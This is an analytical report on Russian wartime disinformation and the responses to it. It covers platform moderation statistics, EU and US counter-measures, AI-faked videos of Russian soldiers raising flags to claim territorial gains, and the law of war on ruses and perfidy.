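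The same problem recurs on a smaller scale with every large air raid. Moonshot notes that Russian-aligned accounts release false stories during mass missile strikes, before accurate information is available. At that point officials know little more than anyone else, and the most useful thing they can publish may be the time of their next update.

### Whom Ukrainians believe

All of this depends on people believing the official who issues the denial. The best-known figure is that 95 percent of Ukrainians had confidence in their army in 2023, but it is three years old and measures respect for an institution. Someone who respects the army may still doubt its communiqués about a particular town.

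In a more recent survey, the Kyiv firm Rating Group polled 2,000 Ukrainians for the Lviv Media Forum and International Media Support. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, the survey found that Telegram has become the dominant news platform, although trust in digital platforms is very low. Low trust gives some protection against fakes on Telegram, but officials also post denials there, and people who half-believe everything on the platform may discount the denial as much as the fake.

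Малачинський (2025) recommends regular prebunking on the United News telethon and expects it to strengthen trust in national media. But critics already consider the telethon too close to the government, and it could just as well weaken the prebunks if viewers take them for another government message. StopFake or a brigade's own press officer might be more convincing to those viewers.

A survey could settle some of this by asking whether people believe the General Staff when it reports a success and when it reports a retreat, then asking again after a town has fallen. If belief dropped after a late admission but not after a prompt one, the army would know how much trust it loses by staying silent. Questions about confidence in "the armed forces" can't measure that.

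## Platforms, allies and sanctions

Ukrainian officials can deny a fake within minutes, but they can't take it down. Foreign companies run Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Telegram, and only they can delete a clip from their platforms worldwide or see which phone uploaded it. Foreign governments can freeze the money of the people behind a fake. American courts can take away any web address ending in .com, because a company in Virginia keeps the register of those addresses. Kyiv can block websites on its own territory, but it has to ask foreign companies and governments for most other measures.

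### From a flag to a decision

CCD analysts start a request by finding a post and identifying which of the platform's rules it breaks, because being Russian propaganda is often not enough for removal. In October 2026, after requests from the CCD, TikTok removed more than 1,000 videos and photo posts about Alabuga, the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds attack drones, partly with the labour of minors. It also acted against more than 40 accounts, according to UNN's *TikTok удалил более 1000 публикаций, связанных с российской "Алабугой"* (2026), and blocked six of them for breaking its rules on the exploitation of people. The CCD did not say how many posts it had flagged or when, so the case shows that requests can work but not how often or how fast. Nothing in the article suggests that the posts were made with AI.

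Poland has published better records. NASK, a state research institute in Warsaw, monitors Polish-language social media every day and reports harmful material to the platforms. *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026) gives the outcomes for the 46,511 items NASK reported in 2025. An analyst first checks whether an item breaks the platform's rules or a law. In the first quarter, NASK dropped 604 submissions from the public and institutions because they broke neither. NASK reports items that fail the check through whatever channel the platform offers. Moderators may then delete the item, take another step such as adding a label or suspending the account, or leave it alone. NASK counts an item as rejected if the platform doesn't answer within two weeks, and an analyst has to follow up each report individually.

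| Platform | NASK's main route | Items reported | Removed | Other action | Rejected or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Reporting tool with appeals, named contact | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| TikTok | Reporting tool without appeals, named contact | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| YouTube and Google Ads | Email to a named contact | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| X | Contact point, legal request form | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
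| Telegram | Public form | 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Meta's tool displays the status of each Facebook report. When Meta refuses to delete a post, it sometimes says it is showing the post to fewer people, which NASK cannot check. Meta also learns of Ukrainian fakes from StopFake and VoxCheck, but their ratings don't lead to deletion. NASK's contact at Google forwards its emails to the moderators, but NASK rarely hears what they decided. Telegram has a reporting form and a chatbot, but the chatbot returned an error every time NASK tried it.

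Overall, the platforms rejected only 20 percent of NASK's reports, but this figure makes them look better than they were because nearly three quarters of the items were on X, which suspended large numbers of accounts belonging to the Overload and Undercut operations. Without X, the share rejected or unanswered is 54 percent. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues think moderators recognise bot networks more easily than false claims, which require knowledge of the language and the local context; X had one moderator fluent in Polish.

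The platforms also acted more often on some kinds of violation than others. In the first quarter of 2025 they acted on 62 percent of impersonation cases, 24 percent of false information and 17 percent of manipulative material. An invented soldier does not impersonate a real person, so a report about one probably falls into a category that moderators tend to leave alone. The platforms acted on 12 of 168 items about Poland's presidential election.

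In October 2026 NASK announced that platforms had failed to respond to 76 percent of its reports in the first half of the year, up from 20 percent. Part of the increase could come from NASK reporting fewer bot accounts on X, with no change in how platforms treat its other reports.

### How fast, and how much they miss

The platforms don't tell NASK how long they take to remove content. TikTok's Jakub Olek told Forbes in 2024 that moderators removed 92 percent of videos containing Russian disinformation within 24 hours (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *TikTok removes 92% of videos with Russian disinformation within first 24 hours*). TikTok also reported that the share of removals made before anyone had watched the video rose from 75 to 84.4 percent in a year. These figures leave out videos that TikTok never found. Removal within a day can also be too late. If a clip's remaining audience halves every six hours,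 as in the earlier example, 94 percent of its views come in the first 24 hours.

TikTok sometimes delays deleting a fake video on purpose. Its representatives told NASK that deleting a video immediately would stop them from following the accounts behind it, and that they focus on finding whole networks. The delay makes sense if TikTok then removes the whole network, but viewers keep watching the fake in the meantime.

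Researchers at NATO StratCom COE in Riga tested seven platforms without relying on company figures by buying fake engagement from commercial sellers. More than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 fake interactions. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series so far. X and VKontakte did better than the rest, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share.

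TikTok's poor result there seems to contradict its 70 percent removal rate for NASK. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, had a result closer to NASK's. TikTok removed 78.9 percent of the 735 accounts that the group reported for impersonating parties or candidates. TikTok may be better at acting on a specific complaint from an organisation it knows than at finding purchased accounts by itself. If so, countries without outside monitors would be worse protected.

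A clip's disappearance doesn't prove that the platform removed it. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes posts that became unavailable after Moldovan police and journalists exposed the accounts. DFRLab could not tell whether TikTok or the makers had removed them.

### Ukraine and Telegram

Most Ukrainians get news on Telegram, which answered none of NASK's reports. Ukraine blocks the websites of Russian state media, but EEAS and CCD note that the outlets still reach Ukrainians through their Telegram channels.

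Ukraine's main restriction on Telegram concerns espionage more than propaganda. In September 2024 the cybersecurity centre of the National Security and Defense Council barred the app from the work devices of officials, soldiers and employees of critical infrastructure, except where their duties required it. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, had argued that Russian services could read users' messages. The order does not apply to private phones, and it left channels such as Rezident as easy to read as before. Members of parliament introduced a bill in 2024 that would require such platforms to appoint a representative in Ukraine and disclose who owns them.

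The Ukrainian public would probably accept tighter state oversight of Telegram and TikTok. In an Info Sapiens survey reported in *76% of Ukrainians see Russian disinformation on Telegram and TikTok as problem*, 63 to 64 percent supported it. That doesn't mean they would support a ban, and banning Telegram would deprive ministries, brigades and Zelensky himself of a channel they use to reach people quickly, including to deny fakes. When Ukraine blocked VKontakte, many of its users moved to Telegram, and a Telegram ban might push them to yet another platform.

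### What the European Union can do

The Rapid Alert System, which the EU set up in 2019, connects member state officials with EU institutions. A government that spots an operation can share its analysis there and propose a joint response. The system sends nothing to the public and can't remove content. When the European Court of Auditors examined it in 2021, members had used it to exchange information but had not yet issued an alert. Ukraine is not a member state, so the CCD has to submit its evidence through the EEAS or a friendly government.

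The FIMI toolbox is a list of possible responses and confers no powers of its own. It covers monitoring the threat, building public resilience, regulation and disruption, and diplomatic measures. EEAS's *New joint report exposes desperate Russian attempts to derail Ukraine’s journey* gives sanctions, digital regulation and work with platforms and police as examples. In practice, the toolbox is useful for making officials consider several measures together, since exposing a network without acting against its money or accounts may only teach the operators what to hide.

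The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, for instance to elections and public security. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. The Act does not ban falsehood. It gives priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", which a national regulator in the EU must approve. The CCD cannot become one, and most FIMI is legal. Telegram put its EU audience at about 41 million in early 2024, just below the threshold for the strictest duties.

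In December 2025 a TikTok account called Prawilne_Polki was posting AI-generated videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the EU. Galka Reczko (2025), in *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit*, reported that the account had gone. Poland still asked the European Commission to investigate whether TikTok had met its duties as a very large platform, according to UNN's *Poland demands investigation into TikTok disinformation calling for EU exit*. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter and that those duties cover AI-related risks, according to Chinascope. The Commission had opened proceedings against TikTok a year earlier over Romania's 2024 presidential election. An investigation that long can change how a company runs its service, but it comes far too late to affect a particular video.

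The EU's disinformation code, once purely voluntary, became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework in 2025. Signatories report every six months. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok among the services covered, but not Telegram or X. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), which measured misleading content on six platforms, argues that bringing the code into the DSA creates a legal basis for enforcement for the first time. MediaWell, summarising the same study, reports that 24 percent of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19 percent on YouTube contained AI-generated material, and that over 83 percent of those carried no label. Most of these posts were about health, not the war.

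Lawmakers added a crisis mechanism to the DSA after the full-scale invasion began. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess their part in the threat and reduce it. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the board of national regulators, and its decision lasts up to three months at first. The platforms choose the measures, so the Commission cannot use the mechanism to order the removal of a particular video. A fake surrender order that endangers soldiers in Donetsk region would not qualify unless officials could show that it also created a serious danger inside the EU.

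The Act also gives researchers a right to platform data, but Democracy Reporting International found that platforms imposed restrictive terms, long delays and incomplete access even to public information. The data that would help most with attribution, such as login addresses and payments, are not public.

### Sanctions and new names

When the EU puts an organisation on its sanctions list, banks must freeze its money and nobody in the EU may fund it. The EU has also banned broadcasts by Russian state outlets since March 2022. Sanctioned outlets have adapted in several ways.

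| Outlet or operator | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RT and Sputnik | EU broadcast ban | Mirror websites carry their material under new addresses |
| GOLOS | British sanctions | Returned as Europe Speaks, at a new .eu address |
| Euromore | EU listing, April 2026 | Operates as Euroview |
| War on Fakes | US seizure of its English-language domain | Posts mostly in Russian |

Sanctions clearly failed to silence GOLOS, but the case provides little evidence about EU sanctions because Britain imposed the measure, and British sanctions don't bind companies in the EU. The outlet's new site uses the .eu domain, which only people and organisations with a link to the bloc may register. EEAS and CCD do not say whether Euromore changed its name before or after the EU listed it. If it changed its name before, the EU sanctioned an outlet that had already rebranded, which is the opposite of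 what critics of sanctions would expect.

Funding is the more promising target in both cases. In April 2026 the EU also listed Pravfond, a Russian fund linked to GOLOS, which Estonia attributes to a unit of the GRU. An outlet can change its name quickly, but it takes longer to replace a sponsor and find another way to pay people in Europe. No published figures show how much targeting the funding has slowed either outlet.

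War on Fakes lost the most. The US Justice Department seized the domain of its English-language site, and the outlet now depends on other channels to reach people who don't read Russian. The seizure was part of a larger action against the Doppelganger operation in September 2024, in which prosecutors relied on laws against money laundering and trademark infringement. The seizure removed only a web address, which an operator can replace, so the outlet may also have decided that an English audience was not worth rebuilding.

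Enforcement is uneven even where the law is clear. X and Meta have withheld most accounts of sanctioned state media from users in the EU, but sanctioned Russian officials still post on X without restriction. Analysts quoted in TVP Info's *Zagraniczna ingerencja w polskie wybory* found that Radio Belarus channels were still available and proposed that each EU country appoint a coordinator to enforce sanctions and prosecute violations.

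Sanctions on a source don't stop others from repeating its message. DFRLab's *Romanian channel launders sanctioned Russian content for domestic audiences* (2026) examines NTR, a channel that spreads the work of Alexander Dugin, a Russian ideologue under American, EU and British sanctions. Dugin doesn't appear directly on NTR's TikTok account, but 92 of its posts feature Multipolar Press, a newsletter that publishes his writing. Another DFRLab investigation found the Moldovan site Gagauznews still passing on sanctioned material after renaming itself Media Pulse Moldova. To stop this, a government would have to act against local publishers for what they quote, which raises the same objections as Ukraine's abandoned law on disinformation.

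### Sharing the work

The EEAS and the CCD jointly published the June 2026 analysis of Russian messaging about accession, but they did most of the work separately. The CCD studied messaging aimed at Ukrainians, and the EEAS studied messaging aimed at EU audiences. They combined their results in a common map of channels and a list of shared narratives.

The CCD contributed details that an analyst in Brussels would be unlikely to collect. It mapped a network called ZOV, whose 68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 40 VKontakte pages pose as local news for 23 Ukrainian regions and 17 cities. ZOV shares infrastructure with the Pravda network, which targets much of the world. The analysts also noticed that two supposedly separate groups of Telegram channels directed readers to the same contact bot. Such clues help allies more than another example of a false story, because allies can search for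 the same bot in channels in their own languages.

The EEAS and CCD want to exchange such technical and behavioural traces regularly and in a standard format, replacing the "reactive sharing of individual examples" with a common picture. Their recommendation implies that they don't have one yet. In a foreword, Budanov, who now heads the Office of the President, asked that the response serve as a shield against misinformation "rather than as censorship".

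In July 2026, AI-generated videos of fake Polish soldiers tested cooperation on a single case. In the clips, styled as interviews, the soldiers complained about Ukrainian refugees and brought up the wartime massacres of Poles in Volhynia. Within days the clips had spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Ukraine's CCD warned about them on X on 21 July, and Poland's NASK also flagged them. Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos of fake ‘Polish soldiers’ bashing Ukraine spark disinformation alarm* (2026) reports that NASK noticed phrasing typical of translation from Russian, stray Cyrillic characters and uniforms that looked Russian or Belarusian.

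The case needed Polish knowledge. A Ukrainian analyst could recognise the uniforms, but a native speaker will notice bad Polish sooner. NASK also already had contacts at all three companies that own the four platforms, and reporting tools from Meta and TikTok. Some accounts were gone by 22 July, according to the Polish fact-checkers at Konkret24, though one YouTube channel had posted more than 50 clips. Nobody has published when the first clip appeared or how long each platform took to act.

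NASK reported signs of a possible Russian link. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign*, reported this as a warning about a "Russian-linked" campaign. The entry is marked as AI-generated. A country that relied on it would be more certain about who was responsible than the investigators were.

Other fakes that month also tried to divide the two countries. In one, the Ukrainian drone commander Yevhen Karas seemed to say that Ukraine didn't need Polish help. Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Russia spread AI-generated deepfake video aimed at sowing Poland-Ukraine discord* (2026) reports that the CCD exposed the video as a deepfake spread by a TikTok account posing as a Ukrainian outlet. StopFake investigated another video claiming that Polish intelligence had named Ukraine as a threat. A voice detector gave its narration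 an authenticity score of 1 out of 100, but StopFake treated this only as support for other evidence, including the lack of any original report.

Moldova, Ukraine and Romania went further, at least formally, in February 2026, when they formalised the Cyber Alliance for Regional Resilience, which is meant to develop digital security tools through shared platforms. Andrii Olenin of the Ukrainian firm Mantis Analytics, writing for ITKeyMedia, calls it an early step that "remains experimental" and still needs work on governance and data-sharing standards. He proposes building shared technical infrastructure with private companies, which would suit Mantis because it sells monitoring tools.

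The three countries have good reasons to cooperate. The TikTok accounts that urged Moldovans to protest posted mainly in Romanian, with some content for Russian speakers, so the same clip could circulate in all three. Romania, the only EU member among them, can use the Rapid Alert System and complain under the DSA about a network that its partners have found, as long as the network affects people in the EU. The alliance has not published any joint case that would show whether this happens.

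### What the United States withdrew

The State Department's Global Engagement Center had coordinated American work against foreign propaganda since 2016. With about 120 staff and a budget of some $61 million, it exposed covert Russian operations and helped other governments detect them. Its legal authority ended on 23 December 2024, after Congress left an extension out of its year-end spending bill. The department moved part of the work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on 16 April 2025.

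Other parts of the government withdrew too. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert foreign operations and shared leads with technology companies. Later that year the United States ended agreements with about 20 countries on a common approach to foreign information manipulation. USAID, which had supported much of Ukraine's civil society, closed in the same months.

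Rubio argued that the office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans. Critics of the Global Engagement Center objected to its funding of organisations that rate news outlets, including NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. A bad rating could drive advertisers away from an American conservative site, so critics argued that the government was paying others to do what the constitution forbids it to do itself. Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued over this in December 2023. The centre's defenders answered that its mandate covered foreign propaganda abroad and that its grants had paid for work outside the United States.

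Poland's records support both sides of the argument. Outside X, platforms rejected or ignored more than half of NASK's reports, so they can clearly refuse a state body's request. But NASK reports posts in Polish, including posts about Polish elections, and some must come from Polish citizens expressing sincere opinions, which is what American critics feared. The US government also has far more influence than Poland's over companies based in the United States, so its requests are harder to refuse.

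The free-speech argument is strongest against officials who ask platforms to delete posts and against paying for ratings of domestic media. It is much weaker against exposing a front organisation run by Russian intelligence, because that doesn't remove anyone's posts. Congress could have banned deletion requests and payments for ratings while keeping the work of exposing fronts. It could also have required officials to publish every request they sent to a platform.

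Others now do parts of the work. The EEAS publishes investigations with Ukraine, NASK exposes fakes aimed at Poland, and Britain and the EU impose sanctions. American researchers outside government remain active, and DFRLab investigated a Storm-1516 operation against the Baltic states in September 2026. *Kros platformne poshyrennya dezinformatsiyi* (Монастирський, 2026), a Ukrainian study funded by Norway and Sweden, examines how Russian narratives move between Telegram and TikTok. Together, these efforts don't replace the US government's work, and some began before it withdrew. European governments also lack the American power over .com addresses. The Justice Department still has that power, but with the FBI's task force gone, fewer investigators are probably bringing it cases like the one against War on Fakes.

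## What AI means for military information operations

Deleting a clip or sanctioning its publisher takes hours at best and often months. An officer who has to decide the same night whether a village has fallen must judge the footage itself, and such footage became much easier to fake in the summer of 2026.

### The 35 flag videos

ISW suspected AI alteration in at least 35 videos posted between 1 June and 30 August 2026 in which Russian soldiers appeared to raise flags in Ukrainian settlements. Eight were from June, 13 from July and 14 from August. The increase is smaller than it looks because ISW saw its first case on 11 June. After that date, the rate was about one video every two and a half days in June and July, and only slightly higher in August.

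Commercial detection software rated, with high confidence, at least 10 of the 35 clips as altered. The rest depend on the judgement of analysts, who saw errors that the software missed. ISW therefore thinks the true total is higher. It could also be lower, since Russian soldiers do slip into villages to wave flags, and a real soldier filmed by a distant drone can look odd. ISW did not publish a test of how often its analysts wrongly suspect genuine clips.

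The software attributed some of the videos to Sora, although OpenAI had closed the Sora app on 26 April, six weeks before the first video. The makers may have used the model's API, which was still open to developers, or the software may have misidentified the generator.

It is also unclear when the practice began. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 10, 2026* described AI-made flag footage from several sectors a month before the first case in the September study. GeoConfirmed, a project that works out where war footage was filmed, claimed to have found the first case at the end of July. The September study may have applied a stricter test than the May assessment.

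### The right village and the wrong soldier

GeoConfirmed examined a clip that the Russian military blogger Divgen posted on 27 July to more than 75,000 subscribers, crediting the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment with taking Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement in Kharkiv region. According to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*, the analysts matched the drone footage to exact coordinates there. Partway through the clip, a soldier vanishes for no visible reason, and then a flag does too. A researcher known as Playfra compared the clip with a satellite image and calculated that the soldier was three metres wide. Ukraine's General Staff put the nearest Russian forces about 10 kilometres from the settlement.

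Geolocation used to be good evidence that a soldier had been in a village because the footage was hard to fake. Matching a building in the video to a map confirmed where the building was, but not that the soldier had stood beside it. Analysts did not need to check that separately, since the easiest way to get the footage was to send a soldier there. Once software can add the soldier, even a perfect match shows only that someone flew a camera over the village. Several Russian bloggers posted maps or reference points with their clips to help viewers locate them, so accurate geolocation had become part of the deception.

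Even a genuine video of a soldier waving a flag is weaker evidence of territorial control than it used to be. Soldiers from both sides can get deep into ground the other holds, as Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for June 29-July 6, 2026* explains, while drones make it deadly to walk about even behind one's own line. In the videos from Kostiantynivka, the soldiers stay close to buildings, wave the flag briefly and go back into cover. The team's open-source investigators concluded that the footage did not show control. A single clip can therefore mislead viewers about both whether the soldier was there and whether Russia holds the place.

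Checking the human figure in a clip is still useful for now, and the simplest test is scale. If a house known to be 10 metres wide spans 100 pixels, each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so a soldier beside it who is 40 pixels tall would be four metres tall. Other clips had visible errors. At Mykolaipillia, a flag melted into a roof. At Khrystoforivka, a flag unfurled with no wind, and the man holding it, who wore no helmet, disappeared from the head down.

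Better generators will make fewer of these mistakes, and ISW reports that the clips increasingly get past software that inspects pixels. Checks that don't depend on the maker's carelessness should stay useful for longer. Analysts can look for the original drone footage from before the soldier was added. A blogger suggested that the Bilyi Kolodiaz original came from a private chat used by the regiment's commander. Analysts can also wait for evidence from the other side. ISW infers that Russians have entered a building when Ukrainian forces publish footage of themselves striking it, because a defender has little reason to fake such footage. Maps that rely on this evidence will lag behind real advances.

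Satellite images may be the next target for AI fakery. ISW warns that Google Earth's image tool, Nano Banana, let users generate false imagery of military sites despite Google's terms of use. Playfra's measurement relied on a satellite image, so analysts will need to get such images from a supplier they trust rather than from social media posts.

### How a false capture reached two presidents

The fighting over Kostiantynivka shows how a false report spreads. In mid-June Brigadier General Alexander Bakulin, who commanded Ukraine's 19th Army Corps, said that Russian units had reported capturing the town and then attacked it to make the report true. He estimated that 93 to 153 Russians had entered the town, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the flag may be fake* (2026). On 3 July the Russian Defence Ministry announced the town's "complete liberation", and Putin made the same claim at a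 meeting with his commanders. On 3 and 4 July Russian sources posted at least four videos of flags in the town that were suspected or confirmed to be AI-altered.

Putin told Trump in a call on 4 July that Ukraine's European partners had a false picture of the front, according to a Kremlin aide cited in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 5, 2026*. Conflict Intelligence Team noticed that the map displayed at the commanders' meeting was legible, although such maps are normally blurred, and thought this was probably meant for the call and the coming NATO summit. The map showed Russia holding some ground it had not yet taken.

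The call shows that the false claim reached the American president, but not that he believed it or that any AI video reached him. On 5 July ISW was not ready to say whether the Defence Ministry's own Kostiantynivka footage was altered. Some of Conflict Intelligence Team had expected most of the town to fall by midsummer, so Putin's claim, though premature, was quite plausible to anyone following the war from a distance.

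Russian sources also used fakes to hide territorial losses. Zelensky announced on 12 August that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements around Oleksandrivka, and ISW estimated that they had retaken about 627 square kilometres there and in a neighbouring sector. Two days later a Russian source posted footage that supposedly showed soldiers still holding several of the settlements. The software flagged the scenes from six of them.

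The biggest false claim came in October, when Russian commanders told Putin they had captured Dobropillia, a town in Donetsk region. Putin announced the capture, and the Defence Ministry released footage of soldiers waving flags. In one shot the flag jumps, as if reattached to the pole by its opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, who heads Conflict Intelligence Team, told the Financial Times that neither compression nor a faulty sensor could explain this. Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, according to *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the newspaper's 9 November report.

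A person familiar with Putin's thinking told the newspaper that an officer boasts to a colonel, the colonel to a general, and so on up to the commander-in-chief, by which time the troops have already retreated. UNN's summary goes further, reporting that commanders probably pass the actual AI videos up to Putin. The accounts in The New Voice of Ukraine and *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* (McHardy, 2026) support only the weaker conclusion that false claims reach him.

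It is unclear whether Putin believes these claims. Two former senior Kremlin officials told the Financial Times in June that he was increasingly deluded about the war, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026). Conflict Intelligence Team noted that the July map avoided claims that were easy to refute, which made it a picture "in which the high command can easily believe". But the claims also help Putin in talks with Washington, so he has a reason to repeat them even if he knows they are false. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* describes the top command as either unaware of the truth or unwilling to admit it.

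### A local habit or a Kremlin campaign

In May, ISW took the clips' growing sophistication as a sign of a coordinated Kremlin campaign, but by September it attributed them to a grassroots effort by some bloggers and a subset of units. The May inference was weak because video generators were improving for everybody, and one enthusiast with a better tool would also have produced more polished clips.

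The September evidence is stronger. ISW found that the videos featured at least ten regiments and brigades, a small part of the Russian army. One of them, the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade, appeared repeatedly on a single blogger's channel, which credited it with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of the real Russian line. A Ukrainian military observer had said in March that the brigade's superiors were investigating it for exaggerated reports. Some Russian bloggers mock the practice as "neural flag-sticking".

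Russian and Western observers report that senior Russian officers also punish subordinates for faking gains with AI. On 30 July a Telegram source that covers Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces claimed that its commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the head of the 127th regiment and a battalion commander over the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that on 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said the command had recently removed a regimental commander near Dobropillia. ISW, which discussed Lee's report the same day, could not tell whether this dismissal, if it happened, was an isolated case or an attempt at reform. Neither report shows whether the officers lost their posts for lying or because the fakes drew ridicule.

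On the Russian side, the Defence Ministry reposted several of the clips, the state news agency TASS carried suspect footage, and the official channel of the 3rd Combined Arms Army published at least two suspected fakes. On 27 August General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, claimed the capture of Pyskunivka, a village in Donetsk region, and the software flagged scenes said to have been filmed there. Khomenko's *Russia Turns to AI-Made “Victory Videos” as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall* reports that in May Ukraine's CCD had already rejected as fake a video of soldiers from the 81st Airmobile Brigade supposedly surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village.

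Both accounts can be right because they concern different acts. Units and bloggers seem to make the clips, and the state uses the ones that suit it. On Healey's scale of state responsibility this looks like "encouraged", the stage at which officials endorse or repeat what others do. Monthly totals can't show whether somebody is directing the work. Somebody probably is if clips from unrelated units share the same generator, editing style and source footage, and if they were prepared before the ministry announced a capture.

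The practice continued into the winter and spread beyond flags. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka, which a blogger posted on 15 November. The clip, which ISW considers AI-doctored, credits the 3rd Army Corps, which had featured in earlier suspected fakes.

### When an army believes its own forgery

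Russian commanders were exaggerating their successes long before they had video generators. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 30, 2026* quotes Zelensky's count of 15 Kremlin deadlines since 2022 for taking all of Donetsk region, most of which had passed unmet by then. An officer who must report success by a set date but can't achieve it has an obvious motive to invent it.

AI makes it easier for officers to fake evidence that they control a position. A colonel who wanted footage from a village used to need soldiers who could get there alive. The video was a poor measure of control, but it at least showed that someone had reached the village. An altered video can look the same without showing even that. A Russian channel called Donetsk Infantry described a commander who hid the loss of ground for a long time by sending flag videos up the chain, until someone noticed a soldier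 whose feet did not touch the ground.

False positives lead to bad orders. "Then the next orders that come in are based on us holding it," the Financial Times' source said, adding that heavy losses followed on both sides. A regiment told to attack from a village it doesn't hold must first take the village, without the time or artillery that a planned assault would get. Gunners may hold their fire to avoid hitting friendly troops who are not there. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who complained in October that falsified reports were misleading commanders.

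The evidence for all this comes from one anonymous insider and some angry bloggers. Nobody has matched a particular altered clip to a particular failed attack, so the number of deaths these clips have caused is unknown. The mechanism is still believable, and it creates problems for Ukraine as well as Russia. Ukraine can exploit the mistakes of an enemy who is wrong about where his own troops are, but a Russian president who thinks he is winning has less reason to negotiate.

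### Ukraine's own synthetic media

Ukraine's Foreign Ministry openly uses a synthetic spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to read consular statements. The ministry introduced her in May 2024 and modelled her on a real singer, with the singer's consent. The Forum for Ukrainian Studies describes her as delivering scripted statements in several languages. People write the scripts, and each video carries a QR code that links to the text on the ministry's website. A viewer who doubts a clip of her can check it in seconds, which is easier than checking most clips of a human official. Anyone can still copy her recognisable face, so protection against fakes depends on viewers knowing about the code and using it.

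Nobody has established who made the fakes of Putin. They include the surrender clips of 2022 and a false address that radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast on 5 June 2023. In the address, a synthetic Putin said that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border, declared martial law and a general mobilisation, and told residents of three regions to evacuate. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that hackers had got into the broadcasts. The fake suited Ukraine, which was about to begin a counteroffensive, but Russian opponents of the war also had a motive.

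### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, allows armies to deceive one another through ruses of war, such as "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation." But Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to want to negotiate under a flag of truce.

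Whether a deception is a ruse or perfidy depends on what the lie is about. A lie about where the tanks are or what the president has ordered is normally a ruse, but a lie about whether someone is protected from attack may be perfidy. The US Army's 1956 manual, *The Law of Land Warfare*, since replaced, gave examples that fit synthetic media well. It allowed bogus orders supposedly from the enemy's commander, and it allowed a small force to demand that a larger one surrender by falsely claiming to have surrounded it. But it called it treacherous to broadcast falsely that the two sides had agreed an armistice.

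| Synthetic media | Likely legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| President falsely orders troops to surrender | Ruse | The lie concerns an order |
| President falsely announces a ceasefire, and the enemy attacks troops who leave cover | Perfidy | The troops relied on a protection that did not exist |
| Invented soldiers surrender in a clip meant to lower morale | Propaganda, not perfidy | Nobody spares or approaches them |
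| A cloned voice offers a unit's surrender, and an ambush kills those who come to accept it | Perfidy | The enemy held back because the law required it |
| A false evacuation notice sends civilians onto a shelled road | Possibly unlawful on other grounds | The treaty requires constant care to spare civilians |

On this reading, the fake Zelensky video of March 2022, however outrageous, was probably a lawful ruse as far as it was aimed at soldiers. Any Ukrainian soldiers who obeyed it would have become prisoners of war, and shooting them would have been a crime regardless of why they surrendered. The video would be harder to defend as a ruse if the speaker had promised safe passage and Russian troops had then fired on those who accepted. The break-ins at the media companies raise separate questions under Ukrainian criminal law.

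Article 39 of Additional Protocol I makes it less certain that the ruse is lawful. It forbids using an enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms to assist military operations, and lawyers could argue that a synthetic commander in Ukrainian uniform violates this rule. But the drafters were thinking of people wearing the uniform, and a false radio order in the enemy's name has long been accepted as a ruse. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reads the ban on enemy uniforms more narrowly.

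Lawful fakes can still undermine the purpose of the law of war. Surrender depends on both sides believing a signal when either could shoot. After enough false surrenders, even ones posted only for propaganda, soldiers may hesitate to accept a real one, and people trying to surrender may be killed.

### Should democratic armies do the same?

Supporters of covert synthetic media have a serious argument. A cloned voice that sends an enemy battalion down the wrong road for an hour might save lives on both sides that would be lost in an attack. Armies already use dummy tanks and false radio traffic to mislead the enemy. It would be odd to refuse one kind of deception while practising the rest, and the enemy will not refuse it.

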